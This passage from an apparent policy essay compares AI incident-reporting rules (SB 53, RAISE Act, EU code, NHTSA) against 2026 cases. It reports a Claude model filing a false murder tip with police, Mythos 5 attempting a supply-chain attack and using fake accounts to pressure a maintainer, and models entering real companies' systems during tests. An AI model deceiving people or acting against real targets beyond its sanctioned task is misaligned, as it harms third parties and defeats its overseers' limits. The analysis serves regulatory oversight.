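The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of systemic-risk models must report such incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines that run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

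| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Crash with a listed outcome | Five days, or the next month |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Five days |
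| EU code of practice | Death | Ten days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |

The difference between the definitions matters most for ordinary harm. If someone dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, the death could be a serious incident in Europe, because the advice may have led to it indirectly. In California it probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far short of a catastrophe. The European rule covers more incidents, but officials will have to decide what "indirectly" means when the person was already ill or had also consulted a doctor.

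### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the website gave no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't barred it from submitting forms.

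Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the records of the website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. It makes reporting mandatory only for frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small model from 2025 is very unlikely to have passed that threshold, since most of Anthropic's larger 2026 models didn't.

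A larger model that did the same thing wouldn't have triggered the duty either. The tip injured nobody and involved no stolen weights. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developer, but this model deceived the police, and the tip showed no increase in the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's definition probably wouldn't cover the tip, since it led to none of the listed harms.

That seems a reasonable result for one piece of spam, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The delay is more worrying because, even if the law had covered the tip, Anthropic's 15 days would have started only when it discovered what the model had done. A company could therefore leave its transcripts unread for a year without missing a deadline. Under a definition of notice as broad as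 NHTSA's, an official could at least argue that the company had the information from the day its computers recorded it.

### The attack on a software project

The more serious event happened during a test by Britain's AISI in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. AISI (2026) describes the worst case as an attempted supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people's programs rely on. The model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

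The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team had noticed data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network on 28 July, and it published a report a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge across several models and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

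Mythos 5 may well exceed 10^26 operations, though Anthropic hasn't published a figure. Assuming that it does, Anthropic still probably had no duty to report the attack under SB 53:

| Part of the definition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights, with death or injury | No, the model's weights were not involved |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, AISI found no harm |
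| Loss of control, with death or injury | No, whether or not a test that went this far counts as loss of control |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | No, the model deceived a software maintainer |

The attack falls outside the law because of whom the model deceived and because nobody got hurt. The exclusion for evaluations would not have been enough by itself to exempt it. AISI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to get the model to deceive strangers, so Anthropic could not easily have argued that the test was meant to bring out this behaviour.

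Both of those facts depended partly on luck. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had disabled a hospital's computers, a patient's death could have made the same conduct reportable. The EU's definition also depends on the outcome, since a failed attempt hasn't led to any of the harms on its list. A regulator that wants to know how models behave learns about as much from the failed attack as from a successful one.

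Excusing such conduct because the model thought it was in a simulation would also be a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. If an incident rule depended on what a model believed, developers would have an excuse that officials could rarely disprove.

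### Incidents that nobody was looking for

AISI caught its incident because a security team was monitoring the network. Other cases in 2026 were discovered only after someone reviewed old records.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a contractor's misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the search missed some transcripts. In August, the company came across a fourth incident, from January, while assembling material for METR.

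Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would have taken people 153,000 hours, about a year's work for a hundred people. A regulator can't realistically repeat such a search with its own staff, so it has to rely on the developer, and in this case on the developer's own model, to look for the failures.

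The developer also chooses when to look for incidents. In a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted that the company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident known at the time dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Reporting rules can make this worse. A developer that searches thoroughly will find more incidents, file more reports and attract more criticism than one that doesn't search, much as a carmaker with good data reports more crashes. Heavy penalties for incidents discovered late would give companies another reason not to review old files. It would be better to require developers to keep transcripts of automated tests and search them regularly, and to penalise those that don't. But that duty has to apply before any incident occurs, so the law needs another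 trigger, such as company size, to determine which developers it covers. NHTSA's order also depends on a list of companies.

California has no such list, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information in January 2026. If the emergency office doesn't know which developers should be reporting, it can't notice which ones haven't. A short quarterly statement from each frontier developer that it has searched its records and found nothing reportable would fix much of this. NHTSA had reason to drop such statements for over a hundred companies, but reading eight every quarter would take California a day or two a year.

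### How many reports an office can read

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) treats the triage of incident information, or deciding which reports need attention first, as one of the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Carnegie also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims conflict if the office handling the reports is small, because a broad definition of an incident can produce more reports than its staff can review, and narrowing the definition can exclude warnings the office needs.

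The crash figures understate the work of screening AI incident reports. An NHTSA analyst can usually screen a crash in 15 minutes because the form records simple facts. Suppose three-quarters of AI reports take two hours each, and the rest take 40 because someone has to read long transcripts and question the developer. The average is then 11.5 hours, so three people who each spend 1,500 hours a year on screening could handle about 390 reports a year.

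A definition that covered every unsanctioned action on the internet could easily exceed that. In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs included at least one such action. At that rate, a company that did 100,000 similar runs a year would have to report about 8,200 of them, which would take 63 officials to handle. This is a high estimate because AISI's settings made such actions unusually likely, but it covers only one company's tests and leaves out its customers' use.

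At the other extreme, SB 53's definition seems to cover none of the 2026 events described here. From 1 January 2027, the law requires the emergency office to publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could be nearly empty after a year in which models broke into real systems, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

One of many options between these extremes is a law that requires a report whenever a model, without authorisation, enters a real computer system or attacks someone outside a test. On the evidence published so far, Anthropic would have had 13 cases to report in 2026: the four incidents it found itself and the nine Mythos 5 runs that, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), affected real people or organisations. At 40 hours each, they would take 520 hours.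 If eight companies each had as many, three people could handle them all with a little time to spare.

That estimate could be too low, because the search behind it covered mostly tests and training, and customers may have similar problems that nobody has found. But a regulator can start with this kind of definition and adjust it, as NHTSA has done three times.

Minor events, such as the Philadelphia tip, could go into a monthly table with one line each, much as NHTSA treats small collisions. An official could skim the table for patterns, for example a sudden rise in forms that models submit to government websites, without opening a file on every case.

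SB 53 already helps somewhat with triage. The emergency office must review reports from frontier developers, but it can choose which reports from the public to read. It can also let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard, so that neither side would have to handle the same incident twice. But a report only has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to say how it found the incident or how long that took, although the answers would show whether it was looking for incidents.

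### Waiting for a catastrophe

A more basic objection to incident triggers is that they act after the harm. This is tolerable for cars because each crash does limited harm and the next one can be prevented. It works poorly for a biological weapon, where the first incident could kill thousands of people. Three of the four incident categories in SB 53 require harm to have already happened, so for the worst risks the law may do little more than document the harm afterward.

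Supporters of incident reporting can reply that near misses usually come before serious harm and that companies can be required to report them. The 2026 events give this some support. Nobody died when Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code, but the attempt showed that a model would attack outsiders to complete a task, and AISI and Anthropic were able to study why. The fourth category in SB 53 applies the same idea to models that deceive their developers.

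Near misses are a better guide to some dangers than others. A model that ignores limits will probably do so many times in tests and minor tasks before it causes a disaster, leaving incidents to report. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen may work in secret and succeed at the first attempt. A new model may also gain a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, in which case earlier incident reports would not reveal it. In the last two cases, a regulator needs tests and safeguards before release, so the rules need a trigger based on the company, the compute or the model's capabilities.

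Near-miss reports are also of little use unless they reach people who can act on them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from several companies, so a failure at one developer is a reason for the others to check their own records. Anthropic began such a search in July, straight after OpenAI made its incident public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and allows officials to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention rival developers. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with the emergency office, Anthropic might not have started looking when it did.
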